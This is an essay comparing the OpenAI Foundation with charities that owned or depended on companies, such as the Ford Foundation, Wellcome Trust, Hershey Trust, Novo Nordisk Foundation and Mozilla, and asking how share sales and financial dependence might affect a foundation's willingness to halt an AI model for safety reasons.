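Henry Ford thought charity made people dependent, and he created a foundation mainly to avoid tax. The top federal estate tax rate had reached 70%, and his heirs might have had to sell the company to pay it. According to *Control Stock* (Abrahamson, 2020), his lawyer suggested leaving nearly all the stock to a foundation as non-voting shares, while the family kept the few voting shares. By 1955 the foundation owned 88% of Ford Motor but had no vote. The OpenAI Foundation has a much smaller share of its company's value but appoints the whole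 board.

The Ford Foundation's only income was its Ford dividends, and it could not predict them well enough to plan its grants, according to the historian Susie Pak in Financial History (2017). In 1954 it decided to sell about a third of its Ford stock. The 26% capital gains tax was an obstacle until late 1955, when the government ruled that a tax-exempt foundation would not owe it on the sale.

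The foundation's shares had no votes, which was a harder problem. The New York Stock Exchange would not list non-voting shares, and investors might have paid less for them. But if the shares gained ordinary votes when the foundation sold them, the family would lose control. The trustees' finance committee met almost 20 times in 1954 to work out a compromise. Time's *The Ford Family Sells* described the terms the following year. Shares that the foundation sold would gain votes, and their buyers, together with some Ford executives, would have 60% of the total, while the family kept 40%. To compensate the family for giving up exclusive control, the company would exchange each of the family's voting shares for 21 new shares and each remaining share for 15.

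The foundation paid for nearly all of that compensation. The exchange reduced the foundation's stake in the company from 88.4% to 86.7%, a loss worth about $59 million at the price investors paid soon afterward. Pak (2017) cites an estimate that the family gained nearly $60 million.

In January 1956 the public bought 10.2 million shares at $64.50 each, the largest stock offering up to that time. The 722 firms that handled the sale paid the foundation $63 a share, and it received a cheque for $642.6 million, which Financial History reproduces. The firms' margin was 2.3% of the price. The concession to the family was worth another 9% of the proceeds, but only about 2% of the foundation's whole holding, and it also made later sales possible.

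The OpenAI Foundation wouldn't have to pay for votes in this way. Its ordinary shares already carry the same limited votes as other investors' shares, and its control comes from the Class N stock, which it could keep.

The Ford Foundation gave about $500 million of the proceeds from its first sale to colleges, hospitals and medical schools, and used far less to diversify. It still owned about two-thirds of Ford Motor's equity, and it took almost two more decades to sell the rest, partly under pressure from the 1969 law that limits private foundations' business holdings. In 1972 it reduced its stake without a cash sale by exchanging Ford shares for stock in the retailer S.S. Kresge. The Kresge Foundation, which also needed to reduce its stake in its founder's company, puts the value of the swap at more than $20 million.

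The foundation's assets fell from $4.1 billion in 1964 to $2 billion in 1974, but the fall does not show that diversifying lost it money. It spent about $2.6 billion in those ten years, according to figures its finance chief, Roger Kennedy, gave at a hearing published as the Senate Finance Committee's *Impact of Current Economic Crisis on Foundations and Recipients on Foundation Money* (1974). That is more than the whole decline, so the investments must have made a small gain overall, before inflation.

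Kennedy's testimony also gives reason to doubt that diversification raises returns. Over the five years to June 1974, the foundation's whole portfolio ranked ninth among 167 endowments. Without its remaining Ford shares, it would have ranked twenty-eighth. At least early in that period, the Ford shares had done better than the investments that replaced them.

The Ford Foundation became more independent in stages. By its own account, it adopted an international mission, extended its board beyond the family, moved to New York in 1953 and, as the last step, sold its Ford stock. But Henry Ford II, who ran the car company, remained a trustee until 1976. By then the foundation had sold all or nearly all of its shares, so he was in effect a director of both organizations throughout the sale. If the OpenAI Foundation sold its stake now, nine of its 11 directors would still sit on OpenAI Group's board.

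Henry Ford II's resignation from the Ford Foundation's board made the front pages. By the usual account, he found the foundation imperious and unaccountable, as Ford and Walker write in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended* their estrangement. No family member served on the board again until 2019. The foundation had become independent of the company and its founders, which is good for an overseer, but no shareholder or family member could easily correct it.

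In the early 1970s, while it still owned some Ford stock, the Ford Foundation paid for a major study of American energy policy that favoured more efficient cars. An oil crisis was already hurting sales of large models, so a carmaker was unlikely to welcome the study. The grant is some evidence of the foundation's independence, because a foundation worried about the value of its shares would have been tempted to refuse it. But this is only one study, and the foundation had no power to act on it.

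### The Wellcome Trust

The Wellcome Trust is a closer match for the OpenAI Foundation because it controlled its company. Henry Wellcome, a drug maker, died in 1936 and left his business to the trust, a British charity that would fund medical research. For the next half-century the trust owned the whole company and had no other assets.

Accounts of the first sale, in 1986, emphasise different motives. One article in The Independent describes trustees who were increasingly worried about having all their investments in one company. Another, *Charity and company move along diverging routes*, explains that the trust sold 21% to create a market for the shares, which the company could use to pay for acquisitions. Both motives were probably real, and the second suggests that a listing can benefit the company as much as the charity. The sale gave the trust money of its own to invest for the first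 time.

The Wellcome Trust needed the High Court's permission to sell much more of its stake in the drug company Wellcome. In 1992 the court allowed it to sell up to 417 million shares, which would cut its stake from 73.6% to 25%, according to The Pharma Letter's *Wellcome Sell-Off Sanctioned* (1992). The trust sold fewer and still owned about 40% in 1995, when Wellcome's rival Glaxo bought the whole company.

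After the Glaxo deal, the trust was worth £6.8 billion and had become the world's richest medical research charity. Wilkie reported in *A Wellcome injection of funds* that the trust's director, Bridget Ogilvie, expected to have about 20% more to spend the following year. She also valued the "more stable asset base", because more than a third of the trust's grants ran for five years or longer.

Wellcome now values its portfolio at around £38 billion and credits the sale with giving it "financial independence". The portfolio has grown from £6.8 billion over roughly three decades, or about 6% a year after paying for grants but before adjusting for inflation. No one can say how much it would have grown if the trust had kept the shares, but selling clearly didn't leave the trust poor. The trust still works with GlaxoSmithKline, the company's successor, on the same footing as with other healthcare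 firms.

The company, by contrast, stopped existing as a separate business, partly because the trust, its largest owner, decided to sell, since whoever bought the trust's shares also got the votes attached to them. This would have been a serious objection to selling for a charity that meant to keep supervising the company. That objection doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, because selling its ordinary shares wouldn't transfer its control of OpenAI.

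The 1995 sale is also a poor guide to the price a large seller can expect in the open market. An acquirer usually pays more than the market price to get control of a company. Buyers of the OpenAI Foundation's ordinary shares wouldn't have that reason to pay extra.

### California's health insurers

In the 1990s, Californians debated what a nonprofit should receive when its business becomes for-profit. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, had moved much of its business into WellPoint Health Networks, a for-profit company in which it held an 80% stake. State regulators approved the arrangement in 1993 without requiring Blue Cross to give anything to charity.

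A year later, the Department of Corporations decided that the deal had failed to protect the nonprofit's charitable assets. Blue Cross first offered $100 million, according to Consumer Reports (2013), and the commissioner refused it. In May 1994 Blue Cross proposed adding 12 million WellPoint shares, worth $363 million, and another $25 million in cash. Its whole stake was then worth $2.4 billion, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, and it planned to keep the rest. The regulators held out, and Blue Cross eventually surrendered all its assets, worth more than $3.2 billion.

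The assets went to two new foundations in 1996. The California Endowment became a private foundation. The California HealthCare Foundation became a social welfare organisation, which is exempt from the federal limits on business holdings, so it could own a large block of WellPoint stock while it looked for buyers.

Investors received $10 in cash and two-thirds of a new share for each old WellPoint share, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996). Blue Cross's 80 million shares therefore became about $800 million in cash and 53 million new shares. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that the California Endowment started with $900 million, so it probably received most of the cash, and the HealthCare Foundation most or all of the stock.

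The HealthCare Foundation sold quickly. By April 1998 it had about 30 million shares and was about to sell 7 million of them for roughly $470 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shareholder Selling 10% of WellPoint Stock* (1998). The sale would leave it with 33% of the company. If it had started with all 53 million shares, it would have disposed of more than half of them within two years, counting this sale.

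WellPoint's history gives some evidence of how such sales affect a company's share price. When Blue Cross proposed in 1994 to give up some of its shares, the price fell by about 4% in a day, to $30.25, and the Los Angeles Times reported that investors disliked the plan. Four years later, with the selling well under way, the price was about $67. An investor who had bought on the day of the 1994 fall was up about 80%, after adjusting for the $10 payment and the share exchange. The American stock market more than doubled over the same period, so the sales may have held WellPoint's share price back, but they didn't cause it to collapse.

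Conversions of nonprofit health organizations in California produced more than 20 foundations with over $7 billion in combined assets, according to *Health Philanthropy*, from the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy. Some of OpenAI's critics think the state should have followed the same model with OpenAI. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the battles over health insurers' conversions had established that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public and need independent governance. The new foundations had separate boards, and the earlier agreements deliberately avoided the shared leadership that ties the OpenAI Foundation to OpenAI Group.

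Bell is right about the boards, but the precedent is awkward for the critics. The foundations could be independent of the insurers because nobody expected them to supervise the insurers. A charity with a separate board, a lot of stock and no control over the company is close to what the critics fought in the December 2024 plan. The California cases are a good precedent for separate boards and for selling the shares, but they don't show how such a board should use a safety veto.

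Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment who knew this history, served on the temporary commission that advised OpenAI on its charitable work in 2025. The commission recommended a clearer separation between the charitable mission and the company's commercial needs. OpenAI was not required to follow the advice, and the commission disbanded after it reported.

### The Packard Foundation, which waited

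In 1988 the Los Angeles Times reported that David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, planned to give his family's foundation 42 million of his shares in the company over several years, which would raise its assets from $145 million to more than $2 billion. The technology boom raised them much further, to about $13 billion by 1999.

The Packard Foundation had not begun to diversify as late as January 2003, when the stock it held had already fallen 74%. "We have not started yet," its chief financial officer, George Vera, told The Daily Record (2003). He argued that the stock had served the foundation well over the long term.

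The foundation's assets dropped below $4 billion, and its annual giving fell from $450 million to $250 million in a year, with about $200 million planned for the next, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Belt Tightening at Two Foundations Puts the Squeeze on Charities*. It made 1,510 grants in 2001 and 874 in 2002. It cut its support for the arts and science and considered laying off half of its 160 staff.

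If the Packard Foundation had sold half its stock in 1999 and the new investments had lost a fifth of their value in the crash, its $13 billion would have shrunk to about $6.9 billion, leaving grants aside. With everything in Hewlett-Packard, it would have shrunk to $3.4 billion. The foundation did not regain its peak in the following two decades or so. It had $8.55 billion in 2024, according to ProPublica's *David And Lucile Packard Foundation*, though it had been paying grants all that time.

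The case for selling is easier to see in hindsight. By 1999, keeping the shares had multiplied the foundation's wealth, and the foundation could have correctly said so to anyone who had advised it to sell. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could say much the same today.

Packard's shares also involved it in a dispute over the company's future. In 2001 Hewlett-Packard wanted to buy its rival Compaq for about $25 billion. The foundation was Hewlett-Packard's largest shareholder, with 10.4%, and its chair, Susan Packard Orr, was the co-founder's daughter. It announced that it would vote against the deal, saying its interests would be better served without the merger, as Bergstein reported in *Packard Foundation stays out of Compaq-HP battle over deal* (2001). The shares of both companies fell on the next trading day. The merger narrowly went through the following year.

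That vote is the closest parallel in these four histories to an OpenAI safety decision. A charity had to vote on something its company badly wanted, and it was willing to say no in public even though the announcement might lower the value of its own shares. That is mildly encouraging for the OpenAI Foundation. But the charity was asking whether the merger would be good for a large shareholder, so the choice it judged best was also the one it expected to benefit it financially. A safety halt would require the OpenAI Foundation's directors to accept a loss for the benefit of people who own no shares.

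### How long would it take to get out?

If the OpenAI Foundation can sell freely from 2028, these precedents imply very different dates for its exit:

| Charity | How long it took | The OpenAI Foundation at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | About 19 years from its first sale | Out by about 2047 |
| Wellcome Trust | 9 years from its first sale | Out by about 2037 |
| California HealthCare Foundation | More than half gone in two years (estimate) | More than half gone by 2030 |

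Ford's pace did little harm because the Ford Foundation had no vote in the company and made no decisions about its cars. The OpenAI Foundation would be ruling on models while it sold its shares, and the shares it still held would influence it. At Ford's pace, it would own OpenAI shares well after its warrant expires in 2040. The California pace is much more useful and is close to what US securities rules would probably allow.

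It is harder to judge whether investors could absorb the shares that fast. The Ford Foundation sold 19% of Ford Motor Company in a single offering, a little less than the roughly 22% of OpenAI that the OpenAI Foundation probably holds. But the Ford sale raised about $8 billion in today's money, and the OpenAI Foundation's shares are worth roughly $275 billion.

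## What happened to foundations that kept control of a company?

Foundations control about 1,600 Danish companies, and their charters usually commit them to staying in control. These industrial foundations include those that control the brewer Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, which makes the obesity drug Wegovy. They are the strongest precedent for an OpenAI Foundation that never sells its stake. The best-known American example is the Hershey Trust, which controls the chocolate company and pays for a boarding school for poor children. Its trustees tried to sell the company in 2002, but a public official stopped them.

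### The case for never selling

Suppose halting a model lowers OpenAI's share price by 10%, and the price recovers a year later. A foundation that was gradually selling its shares would get less for those it sold that year, so it would have a reason to avoid the halt. A foundation that never sold would lose almost nothing, and its L in the earlier model would include only lasting damage to the company. It would also still own the company when the consequences of a careless release appeared.

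*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) argues that permanent owners can also make more believable promises. Employees will be more loyal if they expect stable jobs in return, and an owner that can't cash out has less to gain from breaking that promise. The same logic could apply to a promise to put safety first.

This is a serious argument against a slow sale, which would leave the OpenAI Foundation sensitive to short-term prices for many years. It is a weaker argument for keeping the shares forever, because a permanent owner still loses money if customers switch to a competitor for good and still bears none of the harm beyond the company's own value.

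### How a Danish industrial foundation works

A founder gives the foundation shares in the company and can't take them back. The charter typically makes owning the company the foundation's main objective. The foundation has no shareholders, so nobody can demand dividends from it or take it over. The law also requires it to preserve its capital. Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations* describes a dual mandate to manage companies profitably and spend the surplus on public purposes such as research.

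A foundation can keep control with a minority of the capital if its shares carry extra votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has more than 25% of Novo Nordisk's shares and more than 70% of the votes, according to Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025). By those figures, each of its shares carries, on average, about seven times as many votes as another investor's share.

The Danish Business Authority registers and supervises foundations that control companies. A national committee also publishes recommendations on how to govern a foundation. A foundation that does not follow a recommendation must explain why in its annual report.

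Some foundations put a holding company between themselves and the business. Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* describes one, Novo Holdings, which the foundation wholly owns. Novo Holdings holds the controlling stakes in Novo Nordisk and the enzyme maker Novonesis and invests the foundation's other money. The foundation's board elects Novo Holdings' directors and sets its investment framework, while the foundation runs the grant programmes.

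This arrangement separates investing from grantmaking, but it leaves control of the company with the people who manage the money. Novo Holdings' chief executive, Kasim Kutay, sits on Novo Nordisk's board. If the OpenAI Foundation copied the structure exactly, the body responsible for earning a return would also supervise the company.

### Do these companies last longer?

Thomsen and his co-authors compared 394 Danish foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 other firms from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned firms were larger, with an average of 817 employees against 38. The researchers therefore adjusted for size, industry and profitability in most tests, and also compared the foundation-owned firms separately with large firms and family firms. The table gives the unadjusted differences.

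| Measure | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assets paid for with owners' money, not debt | 52% | 42% |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that a 30-year-old firm reaches 60 | 70% | 20% |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Foundation-owned firms relied less on debt than other firms, even after adjustment. Owners' money paid for 11 percentage points more of their assets. The gap was 8 points among large firms and 6 points against family firms. The difference in long-term behaviour was tiny, and large foundation-owned firms scored lower than other large firms on the investment part of the long-term behaviour index.

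Selection could explain much of the large difference in survival. Founders often set up a foundation only when the company is decades old, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Starting the comparison at age 30 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because founders may choose foundations for companies that are already stable and have enough cash to finance their own growth. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that foundation ownership may result from a company's caution as well as cause it.

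The study also counted a merger as a failure to survive. By that measure, the Wellcome drug company failed when Glaxo bought it in 1995. A foundation whose charter requires it to keep its company will own a company that lasts longer, whether or not it is better run. Foundation-owned firms disappeared less often than other firms overall, but the difference from family firms was not statistically significant.

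In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, Thomsen said that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies because their owners care more about whether the company thrives than about short-term profit. The 2018 study can't establish that this is the cause.

The evidence on profits, at least, is reassuring. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that foundation-owned firms among Denmark's 300 largest companies did slightly better than the rest between 1982 and 1992, although economists would expect an owner with no personal profit motive and nobody to answer to would tolerate waste. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from Scandinavia, Germany, the US and elsewhere, was also favourable, but warned that the model needs a climate of good governance, which can't be taken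 for granted. Foundations that own companies fund some of this research. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, supports a project on *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*.

In the 2018 study, managers left foundation-owned firms less often than comparable firms, but the difference disappeared after a year of losses. Foundations seem to be more patient with managers than other owners are, unless the company is losing money.

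### The Novo Nordisk overhaul

Novo Nordisk was still very profitable in 2025, but its share price was falling and it was losing market share in diabetes drugs. In May its board announced that it would replace the chief executive, a decision the foundation supported. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, began attending board meetings as an observer.

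By October the directors wanted to add a few people with new skills to the board and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted much broader change. The directors gave way, citing the foundation's "control of the majority of votes" in a statement that Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) published. One observer with nearly 20 years in the field told Fortune (2025) that he couldn't recall such a large shake-up at once.

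Seven directors, including the chair and vice chair, stepped down at a shareholders' meeting on 14 November, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). The only directors who stayed were four employee representatives and Kutay, the head of Novo Holdings. Sørensen became the company's chair and remained chair of the foundation.

The foundation openly used its control for commercial ends. Sørensen's two tasks were to help the new management regain the company's "growth momentum" and to find the next chair. The foundation was entitled to do this because its stated mission includes being an engaged owner. Patients also benefit from a company that can afford to develop drugs. But the reasons the foundation gave did not include drug prices or patient safety.

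The episode shows that a foundation with about a quarter of the shares can remove most of a company's board in less than a month. The OpenAI nonprofit's board also had full legal control in 2023, but it backed down after firing Altman. One likely reason for the difference is that the Danish foundation was trying to make the company more valuable, so other investors had less reason to resist. An overseer that halts a profitable product would probably face more opposition.

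### A third of the assets gone, and record grants

Novo Holdings' assets fell from about $164 billion to $107 billion during 2025, according to BioSpace's conversion to dollars. Novo Holdings (2026) attributed the fall mainly to Novo Nordisk's share price. At the start of 2025, Novo Holdings had about as much wealth as the OpenAI Foundation had at the end of that year.

The foundation nevertheless awarded a record 10.9 billion Danish kroner (about $1.7 billion) in grants that year, and expected to award 11.9 billion in 2026. It could do this because it doesn't fund grants by selling shares at the market price. Novo Nordisk and Novonesis paid Novo Holdings 15.4 billion kroner in dividends in 2025, and Novo Holdings passed 6 billion on to the foundation.

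Novo Holdings began building a separate investment portfolio in 2000, and by the end of 2025 about a third of its assets were outside Novo Nordisk and Novonesis. Over the past decade, its results have come about equally from the two companies' dividends and from everything else.

Share buybacks help Novo Holdings diversify without losing control. When Novo Nordisk buys back shares, Novo Holdings can sell some of its holding to the company. If it sells in proportion to its stake, it receives cash to invest elsewhere and its percentage stays the same. But this depends on Novo Nordisk having spare cash. The company suspended its buyback in 2025, when the falling share price made diversification more valuable.

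So a foundation can keep control of a company for a century and still diversify its wealth. The OpenAI Foundation would find this harder for now, because OpenAI spends more than it earns and can't pay for large dividends or buybacks. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also remains exposed to its company's results. Novo Nordisk forecast that its sales and operating profit would fall by 4% to 12% in 2026, and if profits keep falling, dividends and grants will eventually fall too.

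### The sale that Pennsylvania stopped

The Hershey Trust owned roughly 30% of Hershey's shares and held more than 75% of the votes, and those shares made up over half of its assets. In 2002 its trustees decided to diversify by selling the controlling stake. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reconstructs what followed almost day by day.

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the planned sale on 25 July. Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for the factory jobs and began a "Derail the Sale" campaign. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was responsible for supervising the trust and was running for governor. His office had earlier urged the trust to diversify, but he now went to court to stop the sale. The judge blocked it on 4 September, finding that a buyer would probably cut jobs.

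Fisher's lawyers conceded that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified but saw no need to fix that within weeks. They also argued that the public was the real beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees could not run one in a way that injured the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a charity achieves its specific purpose, which for this trust was to care for and educate poor children. An appeal court upheld the injunction by four votes to one, but only on the ground that the judge's decision was not clearly unreasonable.

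By then the trustees had abandoned the sale. Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, had offered $12.5 billion for Hershey and promised to keep the local factories open, but after a ten-hour meeting on 17 September, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject all bids. Fisher lost the election anyway, and in November he announced that ten of the trustees would leave. The legislature had already passed a law that makes it very hard for a Pennsylvania charity to sell a controlling stake if the attorney general objects, because the trustees must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary.

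### What did control cost the trust?

Klick and Sitkoff measured investors' reactions with an event study, which separates the effect of a piece of news from ordinary market movements. They first used the 100 trading days before the announcement to estimate how Hershey's shares usually moved with the market:

expected return = a + b × market return.

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

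| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Plan to sell becomes public | +25.3% | −0.2% | +25.5% |
| 4 September | Judge blocks the sale | −4.1% | +0.6% | −4.7% |
| 18 September | Trustees have abandoned the sale | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

The first and last results are very unlikely to be due to chance. Shares in three of Hershey's competitors also rose unusually on 25 July, but adjusting for that only reduces Hershey's jump to 22.6%. The reaction to the injunction is less certain, because it was not statistically significant by the usual standard when the researchers compared it with 600 randomly chosen days in Hershey's history.

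They inferred that blocking the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including $850 million of the trust's. These figures look somewhat too high, because the researchers applied the 25.5% to the company's value after the jump instead of before it. About 137 million shares rose by $15.80 each, so the gain was closer to $2.2 billion and the trust's part closer to $700 million, which is still a lot of money for a charity with one school.

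It is less clear how much of the gain reflects poor management. Klick and Sitkoff treat the jump as evidence that the trustees had failed to make the company as valuable as it could be. But share prices usually jump when a company comes up for sale, even if it is well run, because a buyer will pay extra for control and for the savings from combining two businesses. Klick and Sitkoff answer that the trust could have collected the gain whatever its source. That is true for the school, but it doesn't show that foundation control made Hershey a badly run company. Some of the gain might also have come from closing plants, in which case it would have been partly at workers' expense.

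Keeping the shares did not ruin the trust either. In 2016 Hershey's board rejected a $23 billion bid from the food company Mondelez, nearly twice what Wrigley had offered.

Klick and Sitkoff also argue that the company became timid because the trust depended on it. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor worried so much about cocoa prices and the school's income that he rationed chocolate and built silos to store beans instead of expanding. Here a concentrated endowment made a company more careful, which fits the low debt of the Danish firms. But his caution protected the company's finances and did not make anyone outside the company safer.

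### How does the OpenAI Foundation compare?

| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's capital | More than 25% | About 22% (estimate) |
| Foundation directors on the company's board | 1 of 10 (end of 2025) | 9 of 11 |
| Wealth outside the companies it controls | About a third | Almost none |
| Grants approved, relative to wealth at the start of the year | 1.0% in 2025 | 0.6% in eight months of 2026 |
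| Main source of cash for grants | Dividends and investment returns | Not disclosed |

The biggest difference is how much the foundation's board overlaps with the company's. Sørensen was the only director of the Danish foundation who also sat on Novo Nordisk's board. The foundation acknowledges in its annual report that his dual role is "not in accordance with" the group's own principles, and it limits the exception to two or three years. At OpenAI, directors normally sit on both boards.

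The Danish board is independent in some respects, but seven of its ten members personally own Novo Nordisk shares, including one whom the foundation classes as independent. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* lists the lack of profit-sharing for foundation directors as a weakness of the model, because it may make them less motivated to maximise performance. The lack of profit-sharing would be an advantage for a board that has to judge safety.

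Outside supervision is more public in Denmark than in California. The Novo Nordisk Foundation sends the Danish Business Authority a list of its grant recipients with its annual report, and it has to explain publicly where it departs from the national recommendations. California's attorney general has stronger powers over OpenAI in some ways than the Authority has over the foundation, but the public learns little of what he sees.

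The two foundations make grants at more similar rates than their ages would suggest. Both give far less than the 5% a year that US law generally requires of private foundations. But the Danish foundation's grants are more dependable because it has a regular income.

We can't learn much about a safety veto from these examples, because the products are so different. Novo Nordisk can't sell a new drug until regulators have approved it, so its foundation doesn't have to be the last check on safety. The United States has no comparable approval process for AI models. A bad batch of chocolate or insulin could kill people who consumed it, but an escaped AI agent or a cyberattack might also threaten people who had never used the product.

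The foundations also differ in purpose. An industrial foundation typically exists to preserve its company, so it would have good reason to refuse to make way for a rival. The OpenAI Foundation could not justify refusing on those grounds, because OpenAI promises in its Charter to make way for a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI.

The Hershey case also shows a risk of relying on attorneys general. Fisher argued that a charity may not enrich itself by injuring the public, but he used that argument to keep a charity tied to a single stock and to protect people in central Pennsylvania. OpenAI's critics might use the same argument in favour of halting a dangerous model, whatever the loss to the endowment. But if the OpenAI Foundation began selling shares and their price fell, California's attorney general might come under similar pressure to protect a large local employer. That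 intervention would be on behalf of the state's voters, who are a small fraction of the people the mission is meant to benefit.

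## What does Mozilla's reliance on Google show about dependence without shares?

A watchdog can also depend on a company it owns no shares in. The Mozilla Foundation, a US nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, owns Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. Firefox sends searches to Google unless the user chooses another search engine, and in return Google pays Mozilla part of the revenue from those searches. Firefox brings in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue, according to Mozilla's (2025) brief in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

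Mozilla released Firefox in 2004, when Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a monopoly on the US browser market. Firefox eventually won 32% of the US desktop market. Google is now the dominant company. In 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that it had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements linked to searches. Google, Apple and Mozilla each control one of the three remaining browser engines, the software that turns a website's code into a page on the screen. Owning an engine gives Mozilla a say in the technical standards that websites follow, and so a way to resist Google.

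Mozilla has no legal power over Google and can't halt Google's products, so it is only loosely comparable to the OpenAI Foundation. But both organisations have a public mission that may require them to hurt the company that pays for their work.

### How much of the money comes from Google?

| Year | Royalties, mostly from search | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $323 million | $267 million |
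| 2021 | $528 million | $1.05 billion |
| 2022 | $510 million | $1.20 billion |
| 2023 | $495 million | $1.34 billion |

These figures cover the Mozilla Foundation and its subsidiaries together. The first row comes from *Mozilla Audited Financials 2014* and the others from later audited accounts. In 2023 the Foundation also reported $65 million from subscriptions and advertising, less than a seventh of its royalty income.

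Mozilla Corporation has depended on Google for about as long as it has existed. In 2006, Google provided 85% of its $66.8 million in revenue, according to the encyclopedia article *Mozilla Corporation*.

The Foundation's campaigning relies on the same money. According to Mozilla, the Foundation itself received $18.6 million in royalties from Mozilla Corporation and other Mozilla entities in 2023, and $7.8 million in donations and grants. Royalties made up about 70% of this combined income, which paid for research, fellowships and campaigns on subjects such as trustworthy AI.

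Google depends far less on Mozilla than Mozilla does on Google. Belfiore (2026), in *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil*, puts Google's payments to all its partners at more than $26 billion a year. Even if all Mozilla's royalties came from Google, they would be about 2% of that.

### Has Mozilla acted against Google's interests?

Firefox blocks many of the trackers that follow people across websites, which advertisers use to decide whom to target. When Apple adopted similar protections, it publicly credited Mozilla's policy as the inspiration. Google, which funds Mozilla, is one of the world's largest sellers of online advertising, so Mozilla was helping to make part of its funder's business harder.

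Mozilla has also criticised YouTube, which Google owns, and the privacy labels in Google's app store. In 2023 it opposed Web Environment Integrity, a Google proposal that would have let websites check whether a visitor's browser and device had been altered. Google dropped the proposal later that year, though other browser makers had objected too.

These are real signs of independence, but none of them put much of Mozilla's income at risk. A search advertisement depends mainly on what the user has just typed, so blocking trackers barely reduces the revenue Google shares with Mozilla. Criticising YouTube doesn't reduce it either. Google could have retaliated when the contract came up for renewal, but the two have renewed it repeatedly since 2017.

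In 2014 Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine for its American users. It still considered Google the better search engine, but it wanted more competition in search. Users complained, searched less, changed the setting and in some cases stopped using Firefox. When Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017, Mozilla ended the contract and returned to Google. Its search traffic and revenue then rose. An internal document later concluded that the switch to Yahoo had "harmed Firefox and left Mozilla in a weaker position".

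Mozilla was once willing to leave Google for Yahoo, partly for the sake of its mission, but it did not agree to accept less money. It insisted that Yahoo guarantee a minimum payment, and told the court that the damage would otherwise have been "ruinous".

Mozilla says its contract with Google has never stopped it from making deals with Google's competitors. Its most recent addition is Startpage, a search engine that Firefox users already queried more than a billion times a year through add-ons. Firefox made Startpage a built-in option in five European countries in August 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries*). But an extra option is a much smaller concession than the default, because many people never change their settings.

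In experiments in 2021 and 2022, Mozilla switched some users' default search engine from Google to Microsoft's Bing. About 26% went back to Google, 9% chose something else, and 64.5% kept Bing. Mozilla cites this as evidence that its users prefer Google, because those who went back did far more of the searching than those who stayed. That is a fair point, but most users accepted a search engine they hadn't chosen, which supports the government's argument that defaults are powerful.

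### An interest in the payments

After the 2024 ruling, the US Justice Department and a group of states asked Judge Mehta to ban Google for ten years from paying for default placement. Mozilla opposes the dominance of large technology companies, but its chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified in 2025 that the ban would be an "existential threat".

Mozilla told the court that the ban would eliminate about 85% of its annual US revenue. Another search engine could pay to be the default, but Mozilla expected Microsoft to offer less once it no longer had to outbid Google. The warning was in Mozilla's interest, but it was also credible. Judge Mehta had already written that Firefox "depends on Google's revenue share payments for its very survival".

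Mozilla also appealed to the public interest, arguing that if it could no longer afford to maintain its browser engine, Google and Apple would control the only two left, and a remedy for one monopoly would have strengthened large companies in another market. It asked the court to exempt independent browsers, meaning those whose makers don't also supply an operating system or devices. The government's own expert estimated that including these browsers in the ban would shift only 0.6% of Google's market share to competitors.

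Britain's competition authority had already recommended such an exemption for small browsers in a 2020 study, and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, had agreed. DuckDuckGo stood to gain from a wider ban, so its support is good evidence that the request had merit.

Mozilla's position on choice screens, which ask users to pick a product when they first use a device or program, is open to more suspicion because Mozilla has a financial interest in it. It favours the screens for browsers, where they help Firefox, and opposes them for search engines, where they could cost it money. Mozilla has made two reasonable arguments for treating them differently. It says that Apple, Google and Microsoft use their operating systems to promote their own browsers, whereas Mozilla doesn't own the search engine it promotes. It also pointed out that under the proposed ban Google would pay nothing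 even for users who had chosen it on such a screen.

### The ruling and the appeal

In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to ban the payments to any recipient. He also declined to order the sale of Google's browser, Chrome (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, 2025). He instead prohibited exclusive distribution deals for six years. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that ending the payments would almost certainly cause substantial and "in some cases, crippling" harm to Google's partners, related markets and consumers. In *Defending an open web*, Mozilla singled out his refusal to ban payments to small browsers as a crucial part of the ruling.

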